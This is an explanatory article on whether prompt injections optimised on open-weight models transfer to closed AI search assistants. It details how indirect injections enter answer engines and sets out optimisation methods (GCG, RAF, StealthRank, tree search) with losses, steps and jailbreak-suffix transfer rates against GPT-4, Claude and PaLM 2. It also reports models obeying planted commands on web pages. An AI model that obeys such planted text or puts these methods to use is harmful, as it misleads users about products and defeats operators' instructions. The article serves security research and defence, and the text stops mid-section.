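# Do prompt injections optimised on open models work on closed AI search assistants?

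## How an AI search assistant reads web pages, and what transfer means

An AI search assistant, or answer engine, is a search product in which a language model reads web pages and writes an answer from them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, ChatGPT's web search, and Perplexity. The text of each page the model reads becomes part of its input. A page's owner can therefore add text meant for the model, such as an instruction to recommend the owner's product over its rivals. Security researchers call such text an indirect prompt injection.

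Many answer engines run on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the owner's product or API. An attacker who wants to improve an injection systematically can instead refine the text on a model with public parameters until it succeeds there, then publish it, hoping it also works on the closed assistant. Whether it does is a narrower question than whether injections work at all, because a closed assistant may follow a handwritten injection and still ignore one that an algorithm tuned to a different model. People often confuse the two claims, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

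### From the question to the answer

An answer engine may not search for the exact words a user types. A Google guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might also set off searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, and may send more specific ones after reviewing the first results. The user's saved memories can also affect the wording. A page's owner therefore cannot know exactly which queries the page has to match.

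The assistant must next retrieve the page. Google requires that a page be in its search index and eligible to appear with a snippet; OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler. An ordinary shop or manufacturer can meet these conditions, though neither company guarantees that a page will appear in the results. The text on a page can't affect the assistant's answer until the page is retrieved. The defence in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores candidate pages and quarantines suspicious ones before they reach the model.

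Researchers tend to study either how planted text gets retrieved or what it does once retrieved, and assume the other. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) divides the planted text into a part that serves only to get it retrieved and a part that carries the instruction, then works only on the first part. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, instead assume that the engine has already selected the attacker's page. A success rate from an experiment like theirs applies only when the page is retrieved. To estimate the chance of success against a live engine, one has to multiply that rate by the chance that the engine retrieves the page.

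Once the engine has a page, it extracts text from the page's code. This is how the page owner's words enter the system, and the extracted text may differ from what a visitor sees on the screen. Pfrommer and colleagues note that a production engine may process the raw code in more complex ways than a laboratory set-up does, so an attacker cannot be sure that a given sentence will survive.

The engine may then split the text into passages and choose among them. On the blog of the search-software company Vespa, Jon Bratseth quotes Perplexity's view that a search interface for AI should treat sections and spans of documents as "first-class units in their own right". This adds another filter for an attacker to get past, since the engine may retrieve the tablet page but leave out the passage that contains the injection.

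Finally, the engine assembles a prompt. Commercial operators disclose little about this step, but San José State University Library's *How It Works* outlines it for a research assistant that searches scholarly databases rather than the open web. The tool combines the retrieved abstracts and metadata with the user's question and sends the result to an OpenAI model. Pfrommer and colleagues use a similar template for product searches. It starts with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), followed by the user's query and then the documents, each under a numbered label with the product's name. The model writes its recommendation from this whole prompt, in which the tablet maker's text, including the injection, appears a few lines below the operator's instructions.

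### Why the model does not separate instructions from data

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt describing the task, d is the data, and ‖ means the program simply joins the two strings. The model receives one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes) and predicts what comes next.

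Older software had a related weakness, SQL injection, which programmers have largely fixed. An attacker types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

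Developers of modern chat models wrap text in role tags that mark it as the operator's, the user's, the model's own reasoning, or the output of a tool such as web search, and train the model to give these roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how closely the model's internal representation of a text's role matches its tag. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could not learn from differences in the text. They then applied it to a conversation that they had placed entirely inside user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the classifier assigned text in the style of the model's own reasoning an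 average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text.

If a model relies more on style than on the label, it can give some of a user's authority to a sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

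Models do not obey every instruction they find on a web page. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, an agent summarised a page that contained a fake user command. Most of the models tested obeyed it in at most 2% of trials; the exception, gpt-oss-20b, obeyed in 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist such commands because they have learned to recognise familiar attacks, not because they track where text came from. If they are right, an unfamiliar injection is more likely to work than a familiar one, which would give attackers a reason to search for new wordings automatically.

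*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space and have no enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how often a particular injection succeeds against a particular product, which has to be measured. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering, but that none of them is a hard security boundary.

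### Injections, jailbreaks and search optimisation

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a class of attacks that induce a model to follow instructions embedded in untrusted external content that enters its input during normal operation. The concept goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on mock applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Instructions planted in a page led Bing Chat to give false summaries, slant its answers towards a political persona, and coax users into revealing their real names.

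These were demonstrations, reported as sample conversations without success rates. For tests on Bing Chat, the researchers could also use pages on their own machine, which the assistant read through a sidebar in the Edge browser, so they didn't have to publish injections where the search engine could find them. They showed that a closed, deployed assistant could follow instructions in a web page, but they didn't measure how often an injected page would succeed through a live search.

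In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to ignore its restrictions, typically to obtain harmful content. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, or at least a bystander. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that one planted document can affect everyone whose query retrieves it. How the prompt reaches the model also matters. Greshake and colleagues observed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt into the chat box, but that such a prompt worked when it arrived indirectly.

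The two kinds of attack use many of the same techniques, and Pfrommer and colleagues adapted a jailbreaking method for their ranking experiments. They see product ranking as the more likely commercial target. Anyone who wants harmful text can get it from an open model on rented hardware, whereas a higher place in a list of recommendations is worth money to a company. A manipulated list is also hard to spot, because a reader who sees only the answer has no correct order to compare it with.

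Ordinary search optimisation has the same goal as prompt injection but doesn't give the model an instruction. Google's guide recommends first-hand reviews, clear headings and pages that its crawler can read, for both conventional search and AI answers. Optimisation can break Google's rules without containing an injection. For example, Google treats separate pages for every variant of a query as spam if they are made mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses. A tablet maker that calls its tablet the best for students is advertising, but it has written an injection if it adds a sentence telling the model to list that tablet first. Some wordings will fall between the two, since a boast can also move a product up the list.

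### Access to the model, and three kinds of attacker

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, and run it. People often call these models open-source, although the term is loose because the training data and code may remain private. Whoever runs one has white-box access, which means they can inspect its parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has separate sections on white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

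Papers don't always use "white-box" and "black-box" as defined. Pfrommer and colleagues use "white-box" for their assumption that the attacker can manipulate the page text as it appears in the prompt, although their method needs only the model's answers. In Ye and colleagues' black-box tests, the attacker has no access to the weights and can't make repeated attempts, which is a much stricter limit than most attackers face.

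In a transfer attack, an attacker optimises an injection on one model, the source, and then uses it unchanged on another model or product, the target. Besides its model, an answer engine has its own system prompt, template and way of splitting up pages. Using an injection under a different prompt from the one it was optimised under is called prompt transfer, and a transfer attack on a live engine normally needs this to succeed too. If the attack fails, that alone does not show whether the new model or the new prompt caused the failure.

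Three attackers are worth keeping apart, because their successes support different conclusions.

A transfer-only attacker optimises an injection on a source model, publishes the page containing it and never adapts the page to the target. If the source model is open-weight, success is direct evidence that injections transfer from open models to closed assistants. The injections that Pfrommer and colleagues transferred to a Perplexity model are not direct evidence of this, because their source model, GPT-4 Turbo, is closed.

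The querying attacker tries versions on the target and keeps what works. Access is hardly an obstacle, since ChatGPT offers web search even to people who have not signed in, but testing can be slow. Google's *AI features and your website* warns that crawling can take from several days to several months, so an attacker who waits for each new version to be indexed gets slow feedback. Giving the assistant the page's address, where the product allows it, shortens the wait. Repeated attempts may also leave traces, and David C advises operators to keep detailed logs partly because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack. Slow feedback and the risk of detection are practical reasons to optimise elsewhere. If this attacker succeeds, it shows that optimised injections work on closed assistants, but not whether the open model helped.

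An attacker who writes injections by hand uses no optimisation. Greshake and colleagues stressed that injections require little skill, money or knowledge of the model compared with earlier attacks on machine learning, and ready-made templates make them even easier to write. Hand-written injections are the baseline for judging optimised ones. If both influence a closed assistant equally, optimising on the open model has added nothing, and an experiment that doesn't compare them can't show whether it did.

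### Measuring a change in rank

For product questions, Pfrommer and colleagues give each product a ranking score based on where it first appears in the answer. With n products in the prompt, the first one mentioned gets n points, the next gets n − 1, and so on; a product left out of the answer gets 0. If the prompt contains only a MacBook Pro and a Dell XPS, and the answer mentions the Dell before the MacBook, the Dell scores 2 and the MacBook 1.

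A single answer is weak evidence, because the model samples its words at random and can reorder the list from one run to the next. The models in the study also tended to favour products whose documents came earlier in the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore shuffle the documents, collect several answers and average the scores to estimate the expected score, E[S].

The attacker's objective follows from this. Let a be the injection, A the set of injections that the attacker may use, and S(a) the promoted product's score once a stands in front of its page's own text. The attacker looks for

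max E[S(a)], over all a in A.

In this study the injection is a prefix to the page's content. The set A might include only short texts, or only texts of low perplexity, whose words a language model predicts with high probability. Such limits help keep the edited page close to the original, so it should still come up for the same queries. Pfrommer and colleagues also mention another possible objective, maximising only the probability of first place.

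A gain in points is hard to compare between products, since one that already ranks high has little room to rise. The share of the gap closed allows for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was available:

(E[S(a)] − E[S]) / (n − E[S]).

With 8 tablets, the top score is 8. If an injection raises one tablet's mean score from 3 to 5.5, it closes 2.5 points of a 5-point gap to the top, or 50%. The same 2.5-point gain would close 83% of the gap for a tablet that started at 5.

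The share of the gap closed differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the target does what the injection asks. The tablet's mean score would be 5.5 if half the answers put it first and the other half left it in sixth place, where it scores 3. The mean would also be 5.5 if half the answers put it third and the other half put it fourth. If the injection asks for first place, the success rate is 50% in the first case and zero in the second.

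## How an injection is optimised on a model the attacker can run

The attacker wants the text that gives the promoted product the highest expected ranking score. This score changes only in whole points, and a slightly better text usually leaves the order of the answer unchanged, so a search algorithm can't use it to detect small improvements. Token-gradient search instead optimises the probability that the model begins its answer with the words the attacker wants, because that probability changes smoothly. Tree search keeps the score and uses a second language model to propose improvements.

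### Token-gradient search

The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from jailbreaking. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) appended 20 tokens to a harmful request and adjusted them until the model began its reply by agreeing. They targeted only the opening because a model that starts to comply usually continues, and because many different complete answers would have been acceptable.

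Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, turned the method to product ranking. Their prompt held entries for ten invented coffee machines, a system prompt asking for a numbered list, and a shopper's request for an affordable machine. The injection sat inside the target machine's own entry. The opening they wanted, y*, was the numeral 1 followed by the target's name, and the loss was

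L(a) = −log p(y* | x(a)),

where x(a) is the whole prompt with the injection a in place, and p is the probability that the model (here Llama 2) gives to y* as the start of its answer. Since y* is several tokens long, p is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. A probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.1. If a change lowers the loss from 4.6 to 4.0, the probability rises only to 1.8% and the product still almost never comes first, but the algorithm can register the progress and build on it.

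Tokens can't change by small amounts, however; the algorithm can only swap one for another. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 640,000 possible single swaps, far too many to try at every step. GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would change if that token stood in this position instead. Each step then runs as follows:

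1. For every position in the injection, the algorithm lists the k tokens whose gradients promise the largest fall in the loss. Zou and colleagues used k = 256.
2. It draws a random batch of single swaps from these lists, 512 in their comparisons.
3. It runs the model on each altered text and computes the exact loss.
4. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new text.

The exact check is necessary because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. The method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best swap available at each step without looking ahead. It differs from an older algorithm, AutoPrompt, mainly because it considers every position at once instead of choosing one in advance. This improved results considerably. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, output specific harmful strings,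 GCG succeeded with 88% of them and AutoPrompt with 25%.

Kumar and Lakkaraju started from a row of dummy tokens and optimised them for 2,000 steps. Without an injection, Llama 2 almost never recommended their $199 machine, but with one, the machine reached the top of the list within 100 steps. A cheaper machine, which usually ranked second without an injection, took 1,000 steps to reach the top. In both runs, the prompt always listed the ten machines in the same order. When Kumar and Lakkaraju tested the finished texts on 200 random orders, much of the benefit disappeared. The expensive machine ranked higher than it did without the injection in about 40% of the tests and kept the same rank in most of the others. The cheaper machine's text lowered its rank about as often as it raised it.

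They fixed this by shuffling the list at every step of the optimisation, so that each swap had to lower the loss under a new order. Texts optimised this way helped much more often and seldom hurt. A live search engine does not keep its results in a fixed order, so the success rate of an injection tuned to one order is a poor guide to how well it will work on a real product.

It is unclear how much the gradient itself contributes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG with an otherwise identical version that proposed swaps at random. Both were used against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model run as an agent with tools such as email. The random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient-guided one in about 25%. The comparison covered only one model and two groups of tasks, but it suggests that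 an open model may be useful mainly because the attacker can run it thousands of times and read exact probabilities from it. Even the random version needs those probabilities to compare candidates.

The search works on tokens, but a web page holds characters, and the model that reads the page may split those characters into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any candidate whose tokens changed when it was converted to text and back, and they allowed only ordinary printable characters.

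### Adding a reward for readable text

Nothing in GCG's loss favours text that makes sense. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, add such a reward in a method called Rank Anything First (RAF). It writes the injection from left to right, one token at a time, after the product's own description. For each candidate token t it computes two losses:

L_rank(t) = the average of −log p over the tokens of y*, with t added to the prompt

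L_read(t) = −log p(t | the description and the tokens chosen so far).

The second loss is low when t is a likely next word. RAF chooses each token in two stages. It first combines the gradient of the ranking loss with the readability scores to shortlist 512 tokens. It then computes both losses exactly for each of these and adds them:

L(t) = w_rank · L_rank(t) + w_read · L_read(t), with w_read = β · (H_max − H) / H_max.

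Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. It is zero when the model is certain and reaches H_max when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With β = 2, the value Xing and colleagues chose, the readability weight falls from 2 at complete certainty to 0 at complete uncertainty. Suppose a kettle's description has just reached the word "stainless". Nearly all the probability falls on "steel" and almost any other word would look like a mistake, so the formula gives readability a high weight. After "and", dozens of words would read equally well, so the ranking loss has more influence on the choice.

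RAF samples each token, with a higher probability for tokens with lower combined loss, to avoid getting stuck with a choice that looks good only in the short run. When the choice at one position settles, RAF moves to the next.

Xing and colleagues tested how much each loss contributes on Llama-3.1-8B, with rank 1 the best. RAF brought its target products to a mean rank of 3.69 with both losses, 5.01 with the ranking loss alone and 5.81 with the readability loss alone. Without any injection, the mean rank would be about 5.5, the midpoint of a list of ten, which they calculated but did not measure. Readable padding alone therefore seems not to have helped a product, which counts against the idea that models simply favour longer descriptions.

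The 5.01 is more surprising, since dropping a competing goal should improve the ranking. Xing and colleagues observed that without the readability loss, the shortlist changed so much between passes that the search had trouble settling. The readability loss may therefore have helped by steadying this particular algorithm. The experiment does not show that readable text generally moves a model's ranking more effectively.

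RAF also fails in two ways. When the model gives one next word a very high probability, readability outweighs ranking, and the text can become a fluent description that doesn't affect the product's rank. If the ranking loss dominates instead, different products end up with the same stock phrases about materials and ease of use, which a defender could spot by comparing listings.

RAF picks real tokens throughout. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, instead adjust the whole injection at once in a continuous space, and turn it into tokens only at the end. Each position holds a row of scores, or logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores can change by small amounts. A language model supplies the starting text from the product description and a request for something that would promote it. The algorithm then lowers an "energy" with three parts:

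E = λ₁E_rank + λ₂E_fluency + λ₃E_words.

The first part is a ranking loss like Kumar and Lakkaraju's. The second pulls the scores towards what the model would itself predict at each position, and the third penalises words such as "recommend" that a filter might look for. If ỹ stands for all the scores together, each update is

ỹ ← ỹ − η∇E(ỹ) + ε,

which is a small step of size η down the gradient plus some random noise ε. This procedure is known as Langevin dynamics. The noise lets the search explore, and it shrinks as the run goes on. After 2,000 updates the algorithm takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

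Xing and colleagues attribute StealthRank's weakness to that last step. A row of scores can represent a blend of tokens, and there may be no actual token that has the same effect as the blend. In one of their examples, a book ranked seventh with the starting text, first with the text taken after 299 updates, and ninth with the text taken after 999. By then the text was mostly gibberish, even though the loss had kept falling.

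The two papers also report very different results for StealthRank. Tang and colleagues give a mean rank of 1.46 on Llama-3.1-8B with lists of ten products based on Kumar and Lakkaraju's data. Xing and colleagues, using the same model and data source, measured between 5.20 and 7.34 depending on the product category. Xing and colleagues write that the earlier evaluation always placed the target last in the list, but Tang and colleagues describe placing it at random. The mismatch is odder because the papers share an author. Until someone reconciles the figures, it is hard to say whether StealthRank beats plain GCG.

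### Tree search

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a jailbreaking method that needs neither gradients nor probabilities. An attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and an evaluator model throws out those that look unlikely to work. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the best prompts go into the next round. An earlier method, PAIR, followed a single line of revisions.

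Mehrotra and colleagues found that success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variation per round instead of several. Pruning mostly saves money by reducing the number of queries to the target. Without it, the search sent nearly twice as many queries, while success stayed within 12% of the full method's.

For product ranking, Pfrommer and colleagues could drop the evaluator, because the order of products in an answer is something a program can count. Each node of their tree stores an injection together with its history, including earlier versions, the answers and scores they received, and the attacker model's comments on them. The search repeats these steps:

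1. **Branch.** For each surviving injection, the attacker model reads the history, reasons about what to improve, and writes b new versions.
2. **Score.** The recommender model answers the shopping question m times for each version, with the documents in random order, and the program averages the promoted product's ranking scores.
3. **Stop or prune.** If a version's average exceeds n − δ, where n is the maximum score, the search returns that version. Otherwise it keeps the best w and goes round again.

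They set m = 2 and δ = 1. With eight products, the average must exceed 7, so the product has to come first in both answers, or first in one and second in the other. Because two answers are a small sample, some of the many versions a search tries will pass by luck. The score that stops the search will therefore tend to overstate the injection's average effect, and a fair estimate needs fresh answers. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the small sample and shallow tree to cost, and note that a company promoting a single product could afford to search much harder.

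The search uses only the model's answers, so it runs equally well on an open-weight model or on a closed one through its API. Pfrommer and colleagues did both, using recommenders that included Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo.

The attacker model, which writes the injections, may be closed even when the source model is open. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5, a closed model, write injections against the open Qwen3-4B, which counts as the source because its responses guide the search. When they replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the success rate of injections meant to work across many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Some of the strength of an injection "optimised on an open model" may therefore come from the closed model that wrote it.

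Attacker models with safety training can also refuse the task. In some of Hofer and colleagues' runs, GPT-5-mini returned a correctly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. Their search also needed a signal for partial progress towards an action, so they kept a judge model that scored each attempt from 1 to 10. On Qwen3-4B, only about 52% of the attacks that the judge expected to succeed did so, and a search guided by such a judge will spend part of its effort on attacks that fail.

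### Optimising over many tasks, prompts and orders

Shuffling the products is one case of a more general technique. The attacker collects J situations, which can differ in the user's question, the order of the documents, the neighbouring pages or the system prompt, and looks for one text that does well in all of them:

minimise L₁(a) + L₂(a) + … + L_J(a).

The search selects tokens that lower every term of this sum over tokens that work only because of a quirk in one prompt, since those lower one term and leave the rest unchanged or make them worse. More varied training examples reduce overfitting in ordinary machine learning for the same reason. This matters more when the attacker can't see the closed product's prompt, because the search will never have tried the real one.

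In the GCG version, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients from all the prompts, after limiting the size of each so that none dominates, and keep the swap with the lowest total loss. They found it better to start with one prompt and add the next only once the text worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B worked on all 25 and on 98% of 100 new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix worked on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones.

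Hofer and colleagues applied the idea to both kinds of search. They optimised single injections to work across 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, drawn from office work, banking and messaging, and held back a set of travel-booking tasks for testing. Against Qwen3-4B, a tree-search injection meant for every task succeeded 45.2% of the time, no less often than injections tailored to each task (44.6%). The success rate of the general tree-search injections fell only slightly on the travel tasks, while that of the GCG injections fell more sharply.

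Optimising an injection for many tasks takes more computing time, especially with GCG. On one high-end graphics processor, a GCG run took about 1.5 hours for a single task and 21.9 hours for all 18, while tree search took 0.6 and 2.4 hours.

A text that works on 25 prompts can still depend on a quirk of one model's parameters. Zou and colleagues therefore also summed the loss over several models, using two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The sum is easiest to compute when the models share a tokenizer, because their gradients then refer to the same list of tokens. This encourages attackers to choose closely related models, which are probably the least informative ones to add.

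Even the four-model run showed signs of overfitting. In the first half, the loss on the source models dropped sharply and the text worked increasingly well on models not used in the optimisation. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the text became less effective on those other models. An attacker who tested only on the source models could not tell when to stop.

### Token noise and readable prose

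The two families of search produce very different text. GCG produces strings of broken words, stray punctuation, scraps of code and sometimes several languages, which make no sense to a reader. Tree search produces ordinary prose. In Pfrommer and colleagues' product experiments, it reads like pushy advertising copy that also tells the assistant which product to name first. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments on agents, it often imitates an official notice from whoever runs the system.

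Perplexity measures how unsure a language model is of the next token as it reads a text. A perplexity of 35 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely tokens. For injections optimised on Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 35 for tree search, 76 for StealthRank and 2,449 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's GCG method.

Readable text can still be conspicuous. In the same test, 73% of the tree-search injections contained promotional wording from a list of suspicious terms, compared with 43% for StealthRank and 3% for GCG. GCG's rate is low largely because its gibberish rarely contains any of the listed terms.

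Some injections combine plain English with optimised noise. Hofer and colleagues left the attacker's instruction in plain English and used GCG to optimise 15 tokens on either side of it. Their "injection prefix" is the noise before the attacker's instruction, not noise before the page's own content. Splitting the noise worked best. On one group of tasks, the attack succeeded about 14% of the time with tokens on both sides, 8% with all 30 before the instruction and 3% with all 30 after it. The noise occasionally included a recognisable fragment, such as a word of assent next to something resembling the email tool's name.

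Xing and colleagues expect readable injections to transfer to other models better than unreadable strings, because wording that is natural to one model is natural to others, while an unreadable string may depend on the token preferences of the model it was optimised on.

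## Why an injection might or might not carry over

An injection optimised on an open model has to work on a different model and inside a complete search product before it can change a commercial assistant's answer. The closed model has different parameters and usually a different tokeniser and different training. The search product chooses pages, cuts them up, adds a hidden prompt and may filter the text, so the model's input can differ from the prompt the attacker tested with.

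Much of the evidence about the model gap comes from jailbreaks, because researchers tested transfer there first.

### Early success and an attempt to repeat it

The belief that optimised text carries over to many models goes back to Zou and colleagues. They used GCG to make three suffixes, two on a pair of Vicuna models and one on the same pair plus two Guanaco models. They added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent the results to closed models not used in the optimisation. The table gives the share of requests that each model tried to fulfil.

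| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A handwritten line asking for an answer that starts "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

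The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a long text that joined all three. A jailbreaker can try these four texts in turn, but a shop can't swap the text on its page between one shopper's question and the next, so the single-suffix rows are a better guide to what an injection could do. The PaLM 2 figures also favour the attack, since Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted it as a success if any one of them was.

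Single suffixes still did much better than the handwritten line on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so optimising on open models helped. But the handwritten line was a weak baseline. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the plain-English part of each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of those requests succeeded.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how far such transfer extends. They reran GCG on the same three sets of source models, made three suffixes from each set, and tried them on 13 open models. For each target model, they measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful answers. A classifier judged the answers, instead of the string matching used in the earlier study. They tested on the same 25 requests they had used to optimise the suffixes, which should have made success easier.

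The suffixes carried over to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but failed on many others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero. All three had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Vicuna's developers had only fine-tuned it on example conversations, and models trained that way were much easier to attack.

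Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves. These didn't transfer consistently either, even within a family: suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. This result is harder to interpret because some of the suffixes barely worked even on the model they were optimised on. Three suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its share of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. The failures of the Vicuna suffixes are better evidence about transfer, since GCG works well on Vicuna.

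The two studies are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result because OpenAI might have patched its models and doesn't disclose what else sits between the user and the model. They don't deny that widely transferable suffixes exist, but they claim that most GCG runs don't find one, and that a suffix optimised on one set of source models doesn't work on most other models. In the journal version, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) describe the transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

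Unreliable transfer only means more computation for an attacker who can query the target, since they can run GCG twenty times and keep whichever text works. A transfer-only attacker has to publish one of the twenty texts without knowing which one works.

Image attacks have also been hard to transfer between models. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* covers more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text, and reports that transferable gradient-based jailbreaks were "extremely difficult to obtain".

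### What the source and the target may share

Zou and colleagues suspected that their attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which makes it something like a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks carry over much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable model in the last row of the table and Claude 2 the least.

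The rest of the table fits the theory less well. The better Vicuna suffix worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and nearly as often on PaLM 2, though with eight attempts per request on PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the theory directly by distilling other closed models in the same way and seeing whether attacks on them improved. They reported that a suffix optimised on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of closed models, but the average doesn't show whether the gain came from attacks on Claude, as the theory predicts, or on the other models.

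Even models that are not copies of each other learn from much the same web text. Zou and colleagues point to a theory from image recognition that training data contains patterns which help predict the right answer but which small changes to the input can disrupt. Networks with different designs learn the same fragile patterns from the same data, so a change that fools one network can also fool another. On this view, a string of nonsense could exploit a pattern that many language models have learned from the web. But if shared data were enough, suffixes should have transferred easily between the two Llama 2 models, and they did not.

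A related idea is that a model might respond to a nonsensical trigger as if it were a meaningful passage. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) presents early evidence that an optimised trigger ends up close, in the model's internal space, to the text it was optimised to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. If other models arrange meanings in a similar way, the same trigger might end up close to the same meanings in those models. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and leaves open the question of why triggers transfer.

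An optimised suffix sometimes has a meaning that people can read. One of Zou and colleagues' suffixes contained an English request to restate the first sentence and begin with a word of agreement, although the search had started from an arbitrary string. In their experience, such fragments appeared more often when they optimised over several prompts and several models. That makes sense, because plain English is one of the few inputs that all the source models reliably process in the same way.

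Readable injections could therefore carry over simply because developers train all chat models to follow instructions. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model respond to anything that looks like a user's instruction, wherever it appears in the input. In their experiments, the GPT and Mixtral models were little influenced by the ordinary content of product pages, yet injections in those pages still changed the rankings. An injection that relies only on this tendency would not need the two models to have similar parameters.

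If a readable injection carries over because every chat model follows instructions, a competent handwritten instruction should carry over for the same reason. Optimising on an open model is therefore worth the effort only if it finds wordings that people wouldn't think of and that still work on other models. Readable injections should be more likely to transfer than token noise, but their transfer is weaker evidence that the open model was useful.

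An injection may fail to transfer because the closed model splits its text into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. This should affect ordinary words less than broken fragments. Different tokenisers don't rule transfer out, since Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on some models that represent the same text with completely different tokens. Overfitting may reduce transfer more. In Zou and colleagues' four-model run, described in the previous section, the second half of the optimisation made the suffix less effective on other models.

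Safety training is a serious obstacle to jailbreaks, but it may matter less for injections that try to change product rankings. The kind of preference optimisation that Meade and colleagues studied teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a request to list a certain kettle first isn't dangerous. Their results could therefore understate how well ranking injections transfer. However, some developers now train models specifically to disregard instructions in web pages, which include instructions to rank a product first.

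### How well an open model predicts a closed one

An attacker who optimises an injection on an open model is using it as a surrogate, whose behaviour is supposed to predict the closed model's. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how good such surrogates are. Its purpose is to find out when researchers can use open models to explain closed ones, but the question is much the same for an attacker.

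Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For a prompt x they recorded the log-odds of the answer,

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false),

which is positive if the model leans towards "true" and large if it is confident. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change,

Δℓ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without the sentence).

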